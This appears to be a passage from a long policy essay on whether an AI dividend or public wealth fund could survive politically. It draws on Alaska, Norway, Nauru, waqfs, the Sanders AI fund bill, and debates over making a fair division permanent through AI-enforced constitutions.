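Alaskans have tried to give the dividend stronger protection. In January 2026 Dunleavy proposed a constitutional amendment to split each year's withdrawal from the fund equally between dividends and services, which would have paid about $3,200 per person, according to KMXT (2026), a local radio station. By May the Senate version had been in the finance committee for almost four months, according to the Alaska Legislature's *SJR 23*. Another proposal would merge the fund's two accounts into one, as in Texas, New Mexico and Wyoming. It has come within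 one vote of reaching the ballot, according to Commonwealth North, a policy forum in Anchorage.

Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, the governor elected in November 2026, also plans an amendment. Keithley would accept a merger only if the same amendment protected the dividend and capped state spending. He points out that with a single account, the state could keep withdrawing its 5 per cent when earnings fell short, and would then be spending the savings that the 1976 voters meant to protect.

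### Norway's soft rule

An ordinary law and a parliamentary guideline govern Norway's oil fund, which has no constitutional protection. Under the guideline, adopted in 2001, governments may spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. A simple majority in parliament could drop the guideline. The central bank manages the money and invests all of it outside Norway.

Norway's right-wing Progress Party campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money. It joined the government in 2013 and took the finance ministry. In 2017 that government tightened the spending rule by lowering the expected return, and therefore the spending limit, from 4 to 3 per cent. Norwegian governments exceeded the limit after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic, which the rule allows because it applies over time rather than to each year. Spending came back down afterwards.

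Prospect puts Norway's fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Three per cent of each citizen's share is about $11,700 a year, nearly twelve times Alaska's dividend, but Norwegians receive it as public services rather than as a cheque.

Norway's honest officials and long-established democracy probably deserve much of the credit for this. But the rule has also been easy to obey, because the fund grew so quickly that a fixed percentage of it gave nearly every government more to spend than the one before. Nobody knows what would happen to the rule if the fund shrank for twenty years.

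### How Nauru lost its fortune

Nauru is a Pacific island of about ten thousand people. After independence in 1968, it took over its phosphate mines and put royalties into a trust to give people an income after the phosphate ran out. By a commonly quoted estimate, the trust held A$1.3 billion in 1991, about A$130,000 per person, but only A$138 million by 2002.

Successive Nauruan governments ran deficits and borrowed against the trust's property. They also put money into hotels, a Melbourne skyscraper, an airline that lost a lot of money, and a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. In 2004, after the country defaulted on its loans, receivers took over much of the remaining property.

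Nauru's constitution restricted withdrawals from a long-term investment fund, but this restriction could not prevent bad investments or borrowing against property held elsewhere in the trust. The politicians who ran the budget also controlled the trust, and in such a small country few people could check what they did. When Nauru started a new fund in 2015, foreign donors paid into it and helped oversee it.

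### Endowments that could not change

The waqf lasted far longer than any of these. Under Islamic law, an owner could permanently dedicate land or buildings to a named purpose, such as a school, a soup kitchen or the support of the owner's descendants. The owner wrote a deed and appointed a manager, whom a judge supervised.

The economist Timur Kuran, in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), argues that founders of waqfs, or Islamic charitable endowments, wanted security as well as religious merit. Rulers often seized private fortunes but hesitated to take property that people regarded as sacred. A founder could therefore pay for a charity, give relatives salaried posts in it, and protect much of the family's wealth from the ruler. Kuran reports that around the end of the eighteenth century, waqf kitchens fed up to 30,000 people a day in Istanbul, a city of about 700,000.

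The managers of a waqf had to follow its deed, which protected the endowment from them but also kept them from adapting it. If trade moved to another road, an inn for merchants on the old one could not easily become a school. Managers also had little freedom to pool several small endowments for a larger project. Judges allowed exceptions, sometimes for a bribe. Kuran argues that the system was badly suited to providing the services that growing cities needed by the nineteenth century. From 1826 the Ottoman state brought the large waqfs under a central ministry, which diverted much of their income to other uses.

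Minnesota's school fund shows a milder problem, which is that a fund can last without making much difference to its beneficiaries. It dates from 1862, and the state constitution forbids spending the principal. The fund holds $2.3 billion, but last year it paid schools only $58 million, or about $68 a pupil, according to FOX 9's *MN constitutional amendment vote*. In November 2026, Minnesotans voted on whether to raise the yearly payout from about 2.5 to 4.5 per cent of the fund, which would have added $33 per pupil. A dividend can similarly survive while its share of the economy shrinks.

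### What went with survival

The best evidence for constitutional protection comes from Alaska, where the fund's constitutionally protected principal and its unprotected dividend faced the same oil crash, voters and politicians, and only the principal remained intact. Comparing the two avoids most of the differences between countries that make Norway and Nauru hard to compare. But the legislature could spend the fund's earnings without touching the principal, so the protection has never been tested in a year when there was nothing else to spend. Norway's fund has also thrived without constitutional protection, and Nauru's failed despite having restrictions on paper.

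Limits on payouts also seem to help, provided governments can afford to keep them. Norway's limit is a percentage of the fund, so it falls when the fund shrinks. Alaska's dividend formula doesn't depend on the state's other expenses, and lawmakers abandoned it the first time it seriously conflicted with the budget. A less generous formula might have lasted. Keithley himself favours the equal split, although he calculates that it would pay about 29 per cent less than the current formula between 2028 and 2036.

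It is harder to say how much having many recipients protects a dividend. Alaska's goes to nearly everyone, and no legislature has dared to abolish it. But the recipients also want schools and low taxes, so each year they have reasons both to protect the dividend and to cut it.

The biggest threat to an AI dividend may be that the government needs the same money for public services. Alaska's legislature left the dividend alone while oil revenue paid for public services, and began cutting it when oil revenue no longer could. In Norway, ordinary taxes still pay for most government spending. After full automation, a government would have hardly any wages to tax. If it relied on a public fund for schools, hospitals and police as well as the dividend, the dividend would compete with those services for money every year, as it does in Alaska.

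This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and survivors are easier to find than failures. Surviving funds publish their value, but a fund that a finance minister emptied in the 1950s may have left little record beyond a line in an old budget. The failed funds could have had rules as good as those of the survivors. The modern successes are also young. Alaska's fund is fifty years old and Norway's is thirty-six, so many of the people who voted for them are still alive.

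### Half the stock of the AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public a half share in the country's largest AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in their own stock, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* suggests starting with a yearly dividend of 5 per cent of the fund, or just over $1,000 for each person. The president would nominate a commission of seven from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful.

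The dividend would go to everyone, which may help it survive. But an ordinary law would create the fund, so a later Congress and president could change the payout or sell the shares. The commission would be independent only if presidents and senators chose independent people.

The fund would also hold shares in only one industry. If AI companies lost value, the public would bear half the loss, which would hurt people who relied on the dividend. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the loss and the government wouldn't, and it is true that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. The fund would also miss the next generation of leading companies unless the tax applied to each of them as it grew.

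Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that the fund couldn't keep control of the companies while paying a dividend. Technology companies reinvest their profits and pay shareholders very little cash, perhaps 0.5 per cent of the shares' value a year, whereas Sanders wants to pay out 5 per cent. The fund would have to sell shares to make up the difference, and would lose votes as it did. If it sold 4.5 per cent of its holding each year, its stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 20 per cent after twenty years.

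Selling shares would shrink the fund's stake, which is a real drawback, but it would happen slowly. It might be avoidable, because profitable technology companies often return cash by buying back their own shares. If a company bought back 4.5 per cent of its shares each year and the fund sold in the same proportion as everyone else, the fund's stake would stay at 50 per cent. But a company that still needs every dollar for computing power can't do this, and Prospect notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both struggled to make a profit. Cameron adds that the fund would never be worth $7 trillion, since investors would pay less for companies that the government had half taken over to slow them down.

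Even a $7 trillion fund would pay a first-year dividend equal to only about 3 per cent of American workers' wages, which came to almost $12 trillion in 2024. The dividend could become much larger if AI companies came to earn a large part of national income, which is the situation the fund is meant for.

The bill had not become law by late November 2026, when Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he agreed in principle with the idea of an AI wealth fund. *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (News, 2026) reports that he asked two ministries to study Sanders's proposal and others.

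### Offers from the companies and the president

OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. According to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, the fund would give every citizen a stake in a mix of AI companies and other businesses that use AI. That design spreads the risk better than Sanders's, but OpenAI left open who would pay for the fund.

By July, OpenAI was reportedly discussing giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Private investors valued the company at more than $850 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. At that valuation, the stake would be worth about $125 for each American and would pay each of them roughly $6 a year at Sanders's rate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that Anthropic,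 Google and Meta should give the same share. If every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5%, the dividend would be about $100.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also suggested a public fund, but Thubron says it was reportedly not part of the talks about giving shares to the government. Altman's offer may not be firm, because Cameron cites a Washington Sun report that Altman rejected the plan in private.

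President Trump said in June that a public stake in AI companies would make Americans rich (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). By October he was telling *TIME* only that he "might" do it. His administration has already taken shares in many other companies, including nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $11.1 billion of federal funding. The Decoder points out that he could make a deal with OpenAI without going through Congress. Such a deal would be quick to set up, but a later president might be able to undo it just as quickly. Nothing agreed so far would oblige any government to pay the public a dividend.

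Public support for a large transfer looks strong but has barely been tested. The research firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults in June 2026, and 69 per cent supported "forcing" AI companies to hand half their stock to a public fund, according to the Financial Express. The sample is large enough to establish that a majority gave this answer, but respondents were answering a single question about an idea most people had only just heard of, and opponents had hardly begun to campaign against it. Even lasting support may not protect payments, since Alaska's legislature has cut the state's dividend although Alaskans have been strongly attached to it for decades.

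### A state that regulates what it owns

The most common objection is that a government would be reluctant to regulate companies it partly owned. Prospect likens this to Norway, which promotes clean energy at home but still licenses oil and gas drilling in the Arctic. It suggests that Altman would probably regard a 5 per cent stake as a low price for protection from regulation. The Decoder adds that a government with a large stake would be tempted to rescue failing AI companies with public money.

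A larger public stake would give the government a stronger financial reason to oppose safety rules. If a rule cut the value of AI companies by $100 billion, the public would lose $5 billion with a 5 per cent stake and $50 billion with a 50 per cent stake. The American government already has a conflict of this kind because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, so a 5 per cent stake would add only a little to it. A 50 per cent stake would add a great deal, especially once voters could see a safety rule reduce their own dividend. Sanders expects his commission to use its votes to make the companies safer. It might, but it would also be under pressure to keep the payments up.

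A fund that owned a small part of everything would have less reason to protect AI companies. Norway's fund goes further and buys only foreign shares, so the government rarely has to regulate what the fund owns. Governments that want to build up an AI industry tend to invest at home instead. Canada's new C$25 billion fund may invest only in Canada, according to Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027*, and the government gave its planned stake of up to C$1.6 billion in the AI developer Cohere as an example of what the fund might buy. Canadians will have to buy the fund's notes to get a direct share of its gains, which excludes those without savings.

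In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes that when companies benefit from scarce public assets, such as data or infrastructure, a permanent national fund should receive part of the gain. Companies would get something in return for their payments, much as oil companies do when Alaska charges them for its minerals. But a government has the most leverage before the data centres are built. Malaysia has already used some of that leverage by making Google's $15 billion investment conditional on the company spending $146 million, about 1 per cent of the total, on local water infrastructure.

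## Should a fair division be made permanent?

Alaska's legislature could cut the dividend because the state constitution didn't protect it. A constitution enforced by AI, if anyone learns to build one, could stop every later legislature from cutting a dividend. Whether a country should want that depends a lot on what might change after the constitution takes effect.

Suppose that in 2060 a country of 100 million people puts its automated industries into a national fund. The constitution gives every citizen an equal, unsellable share of the fund's income, and loyal AI systems run the courts and the police. By 2160 the fund earns $100 trillion a year, and the country has 900 million digital minds as well as its 100 million humans. Some of the digital minds are copies of citizens, and others are AI systems that many people believe can suffer. Each share is $1 million a year if only humans count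 as citizens, but $100,000 if every mind counts equally.

### Why make it permanent?

A law that faces the same risk of repeal every year will almost certainly be repealed eventually, just as a regime whose risk of losing power never falls will almost certainly lose it. If the risk of repeal is 1 per cent a year, a dividend has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. But a later parliament could bring it back. If the chance of that were 2 per cent in each year without a dividend, the dividend would be in force about two-thirds of the time over the long run.

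The case for permanence is stronger if some changes can't be undone. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually end up in one. If each year without the dividend carries a 0.3 per cent chance that whoever holds power will use AI to stop it ever returning, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the dividend will be gone for good within a thousand years. On this view, a country that leaves the division open is leaving the decision to the first government that wants to make it permanent. The paper suggests that many groups could agree to rule out a few outcomes for ever, such as the use of weapons that could destroy civilisation, or inflexible bad values taking permanent hold.

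Permanence could also make a bargain possible. Owners have reason to resist a levy if they expect the next parliament to take more. But groups that disagree could jointly design AI systems that embody their compromise, and give those systems the power to enforce it. Owners might accept a large levy in 2060 if the constitution that guaranteed the dividend also capped the tax.

### Why leave it open?

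The founders might be wrong about what is fair. MacAskill observes in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) that every generation has been confident about what a perfect society would look like, and that its descendants have found its mistakes obvious. In 2160, a faithful AI judge would decide whether a digital mind is a citizen based on what the founders intended. If they thought of AI systems as machines, the judge would rule that it is not, even if every human in the country had come to think that unjust. Writing "every mind" into the rules would also have been a mistake, because anyone could then drain the fund by making more minds.

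The digital minds had no say in 2060, and they might not get one later. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. People could design digital minds that never complained about their servitude, so even a country that was free to correct an injustice to them might not notice it.

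An AI enforcer would also be dangerous because it would defend whatever text it was given, which would make the power to write that text extremely valuable. A faction that controlled parliament for one month in 2060 could define "citizen" to mean its own supporters, and the enforcer would protect that definition as reliably as it would have protected equal shares. Without the enforcer, later voters would have a chance to repeal the definition.

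### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter of September 1789 (*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*), Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that it does not, because the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and take its income but do not own it. He argued that if earlier French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took all the income from French land, the living French would not have to hand over their country.

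He worked out how long a law could last from the naturalist Buffon's mortality table. In a society with 23,994 births a year, 348,417 people would be over 21, and half of them would die within 18 years and 8 months. The majority that had agreed to a law would then be gone. He rounded the period up to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire after that time.

Jefferson didn't think the power to repeal a law was a good enough substitute for an expiry date, because the people can't assemble themselves, they are unequally represented, and factions and bribery get in the way. An expiry date puts the burden on those who want to keep a law instead of on those who want to end it.

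Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and might lapse if nobody renewed it in time. Property rights depend on laws, so property would lose value as each deadline approached, and people would fight over the new terms. He also argued that the living inherit improvements as well as burdens. Repelling an invader benefits people not yet born, so it's fair for them to help repay the debt that paid for it.

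Under Jefferson's rule, the dividend of 2060 would need renewing five times by 2160. If each vote had a 90 per cent chance of passing, the dividend would have a 59 per cent chance of lasting the century. Alaska's legislature has to vote on its dividend every year, which is something like a one-year version of the rule, and the state's record supports Madison's worry. But Alaska also protects the fund's principal, which fits both men's arguments quite well, because each generation inherits the savings, spends the income and decides how to divide it.

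Jefferson's schedule for ending laws depends on the people who voted for them dying. If medicine had ended ageing by 2060, most of the original voters might still be alive in 2160, and their law would still bind 900 million minds who had never voted on it. Madison instead proposed treating people as consenting to old laws unless they objected, but it is hard to count silence as consent when a mind's maker designed it not to object.

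### How judges limited the dead

The same dispute arose in English law over private fortunes. A statute of 1285 let landowners entail an estate, so that it would pass down one family forever. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, describes how judges later let the current holder end the entail by deliberately losing a staged lawsuit, which made the land ordinary property. An AI judge loyal to the founders would dismiss such a lawsuit. AI could therefore enforce permanence much more strictly than past legal systems, in which human judges could quietly undermine it.

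Landowners found other ways to control distant heirs, and judges responded with the rule against perpetuities. *Is the Rule Against Perpetuities Doomed?* (Simes, 1953) traces the rule to the Duke of Norfolk's Case of 1682. Under it, a gift that depends on a future event is void unless it is certain from the start that the event will either happen or become impossible within 21 years of the death of somebody already alive. In an example from the British government's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009), a man may leave property to the first of A's children to reach 21, because any child of A will do so, if at all, within 21 years of A's death. But if none of A's children is a doctor yet, he may not leave it to the first to become one, because a child not yet born might qualify too late.

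Dukeminier and Krier (2003) explain in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* that a father could assess the abilities and needs of relatives he knew, so judges let him provide for them and for the next generation until it grew up. He knew nothing about the generations after that.

The rule covers private gifts, but its reasoning also applies to a dividend. The founders of 2060 knew what their children were likely to need but very little about the digital minds of 2160. England's Law Commission chose a limit of 125 years, probably about the longest a careful lawyer could get under the old rule. Under that limit, the founders' terms could still apply in 2160 but would lapse by 2185.

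Several American states have loosened their legal limits on how long property can be tied up. In the 1980s, the drafters of a model law let a gift stand if it became certain within 90 years whether the gift would take effect. Dukeminier and Krier argue that a bare number hid the reason for having a limit, and so encouraged legislators to choose bigger ones. Washington state raised its limit to 150 years and Florida to 360. Minnesota has allowed 500 since August 2025, according to Gislason's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*, a law firm's page that says the change will help the state compete for trust business. Some states have stronger protection, in the form of constitutional bans on perpetuities. An article excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, traces these bans back to North Carolina in 1776 and argues that laws allowing perpetual trusts are constitutionally suspect in states that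 have one. So a country that wanted to stay free to change its division of wealth might have to make the rule protecting that freedom hard to repeal.

### Change only by vote

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a good institution might resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. AI police would defeat a coup, and AI judges would stop an official from stealing from the fund. But if two-thirds of voters chose a different dividend, the same AI systems would carry out the decision. This partly answers Jefferson's complaint about repeal, since incorruptible officials could hold fair votes and refuse bribes.

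It doesn't settle who gets to vote. If only humans vote in 2160, the digital minds get nothing unless about 67 million humans agree. If every mind votes, the digital minds have nine-tenths of the votes and could take the whole fund. Someone could also win by copying herself. The constitution might require a majority of each group, but then either group could block any change, and whichever group the founders had favoured would have little reason to negotiate.

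The founders would therefore have to protect a definition of "voter" as firmly as they would otherwise protect the dividend, and they could be just as wrong about it. They could at least make new minds wait some years for a vote, which would give existing voters time to respond to a sudden wave of copying.

### Waiting until people know more

MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be. It would put off permanent decisions until people had thought much harder about them.

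People may not end up agreeing, however long they think. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral views to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers are still close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction has taken them far apart. Many people might also reject the conclusions they would reach after centuries of thought, because those conclusions would seem alien to them now.

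Everyone would also need something to live on in the meantime. MacAskill thinks careful decisions about the post-AGI world might take thousands of years, or only months if people were willing to rely on AI advisers. If the reflection that began in 2060 were still going on in 2160, many digital minds could have spent their whole lives under temporary rules that gave them no dividend.

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a more general idea, "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society is on course to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. A long reflection would be one version. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will help. His provisional list of requirements includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very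 low risk of catastrophe. People would also need to keep many options open, reflect on their values and debate in ways that let better arguments win. These arrangements would have to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them, so viatopia also requires some entrenchment.

A society can't easily tell whether it is on track for the best future without knowing something about that future. The idea is more useful for comparing how hard different choices would be to reverse. In 2060, parliament could change next year's dividend formula quite easily, but it could not easily recover the fund's capital once people had spent it, or undo the creation of 900 million minds without killing them or switching them off. A constitution designed to keep options open would probably protect the capital and limit the creation of new minds more firmly than it protected any formula for sharing the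 income.

MacAskill also suggests in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that major new laws and institutions should need reauthorising after a set time, such as 20 years. The period could instead be measured by the amount of computing done, which would suit a society of minds that think much faster than we do. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

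A dividend that needed reauthorising every 20 years would come up for its fifth vote in 2160, when voters could take account of the digital minds. A lot would depend on what happened if they couldn't agree. If payments stopped, people with other income could hold out for better terms while everyone else went hungry. If the old dividend continued, those it favoured could refuse any change. Continuing the payments is safer but removes much of the pressure that Jefferson wanted an expiry date to create.

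MacAskill imagines a global convention that spends a month on a constitution, adopts a temporary one for a year, and then renegotiates. Jacob Watts objects that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could equally describe a world sliding into lock-in.

### Trade between people who disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to agree on what is good, and put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life, while a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share resources. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise.

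Spreading power makes such trades more likely, because they require somebody with the right values to have something to offer. Suppose one person in a million has those values. If a thousand otherwise typical people owned everything, the chance that even one of them had the right values would be 0.1 per cent. If eight billion people had equal shares, about 8,000 of them would have those values.

This could reduce the harm from the founders' mistake without changing the constitution. Suppose the dividend of 2160 goes only to humans, and 1 per cent of them care a lot about digital minds. If each of those million people gave up $900,000 of their $1 million, they could pay every digital mind $1,000 a year. They might do more good by spending the money on deals with the majority. If most people were merely indifferent to digital minds, it would cost little to persuade them to treat those minds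 better.

Forethought's essay describes two ways trade can fail. A majority could ban something a minority valued highly, such as payments to digital minds, even if the majority barely cared about it. Trade also achieves little when both sides want as much as possible of the same resources for purposes that can't be combined. For example, two groups that each want temples devoted only to their own god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no temple can satisfy both groups.

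Threats are the most serious problem. Somebody who didn't care about digital minds could create a million and threaten to torture them unless people who did care paid. Spreading power would give more people the means to do this. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if suffering counts for more than happiness, even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the value of the future. They are not sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats. A wide division of wealth therefore needs at least a firm rule against this kind of extortion.

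They also point out that the timing of a bargain matters. People who are not yet rich might gladly give up their claim to distant galaxies for a secure and comfortable life. Once they have that life, they may want the galaxies too. A fair compromise might therefore be easier to reach in 2060 than in 2160, which counts against a very long reflection.

### Guaranteeing only a minimum

A country could make only a minimum of basic rights and income permanent, and leave everything above it to ordinary politics. Suppose the constitution of 2060 guarantees every mind enough to live on, which by 2160 is $50,000 a year for a human and $1,000 for a digital mind. That would cost $5.9 trillion, or about 6 per cent of the fund's income. Voters could still divide the remaining income in very different ways.

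| Rule in 2160 | Each human | Each digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans count | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Everyone counts equally | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Floor for all, humans share the rest | $991,000 | $1,000 |
| Floor for all, everyone shares the rest | $144,000 | $95,000 |

The third row is still extremely unequal, and some would call it unjust. But nobody in it is destitute, and a later generation could move to the fourth row without first defeating an army of loyal machines. The founders would still have to decide which minds the floor covered. They would have good reason to include doubtful cases, because excluding a mind that can suffer could leave it with nothing for ever, which is worse than wasting $1,000 a year on a mind that feels nothing.

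A generous floor is affordable only if somebody controls how many minds there are. If the number of digital minds doubled every year after 2160, the floor would cost more than the fund's entire $100 trillion within seven years. The constitution would therefore also need a permanent rule that whoever makes a mind must provide for it, and inspectors to enforce that rule.

A permanent floor with regular votes on the rest seems the easiest of these arrangements to defend. It protects people from the worst outcome and requires the founders to be right about much less. But MacAskill warns that committing to even a few minimal norms could lead to much deeper lock-in. An enforcer able to guarantee even $1,000 a year against every future government would need to be stronger than any of them, and anyone who found a way to rewrite its instructions could use that strength for something else.
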